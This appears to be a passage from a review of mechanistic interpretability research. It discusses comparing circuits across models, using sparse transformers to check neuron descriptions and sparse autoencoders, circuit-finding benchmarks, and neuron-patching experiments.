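Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written. The task was to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01.

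Earlier studies of the task of choosing between two names had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This pattern fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their internal states differ even if their algorithms were the same. A better test would compare models from one family that solve the task in different ways.

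Sun and Toneva also prove that if two models' internal states differ greatly, their interpretations must differ by at least a certain amount, provided there are limits on how sharply the states can change with the circuit. A practical weakness of the estimate is that making the variants requires already knowing which components are outside the circuit, and Chen and colleagues' results show that this depends on which circuit the search happened to find.

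### Models with known parts

Models like the sparse transformer let researchers check their tools against a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse transformer and 60.5% of the time for an ordinary transformer with about the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

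They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer to see whether either would recover its neurons. The layer's output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list, as a sparse autoencoder assumes. Yet the average cosine similarity between the true output vectors and their closest matches was only 0.465 for the autoencoder, compared with 0.709 for the transcoder. This is a reason to be cautious about autoencoder features in larger models, where nobody can make this comparison.

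The researchers also trained an ordinary feed-forward block with an eighth as many neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical neuron in the smaller block responded to. This shows that superposition can arise when a network has to compress a sparse computation, but it does not show that superposition explains most neurons in ordinary models. The sparse transformer is also tiny and was trained only on children's stories. Gao and colleagues instead trained models in which most weights are zero, to obtain circuits small enough to inspect.

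Shared benchmarks let researchers compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. Makou and colleagues report that a form of gradient attribution has the best average score on one such benchmark, MIB. Chen and colleagues object that MIB rewards circuits for performing well with few components, which assumes that a smaller circuit is closer to the real one. Other benchmarks use networks with a built-in circuit and score methods by how closely they recover it. A high score on either kind of benchmark shows that a method finds good circuits, but it doesn't show that the circuit it finds in an ordinary model is the only one.

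### Predicting new interventions

An explanation should also predict the results of experiments that weren't used to find it. For example, the account of how GPT-2 chooses between names correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors.

Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions allow a more systematic test. Adding up the effects of patching single neurons predicted the effects of patching them together fairly well, accounting for 84% to 90% of the variation across subsets, though the sums were usually too large, by roughly a quarter. Patching the same groups of neurons also worked on rephrased versions of a question but had much weaker effects on other questions.

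An explanation can predict well on new questions without establishing what a group of neurons does. In another experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, even when those questions had a different answer. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs in order to answer, and there is no evidence that they carry information about which capital is right.
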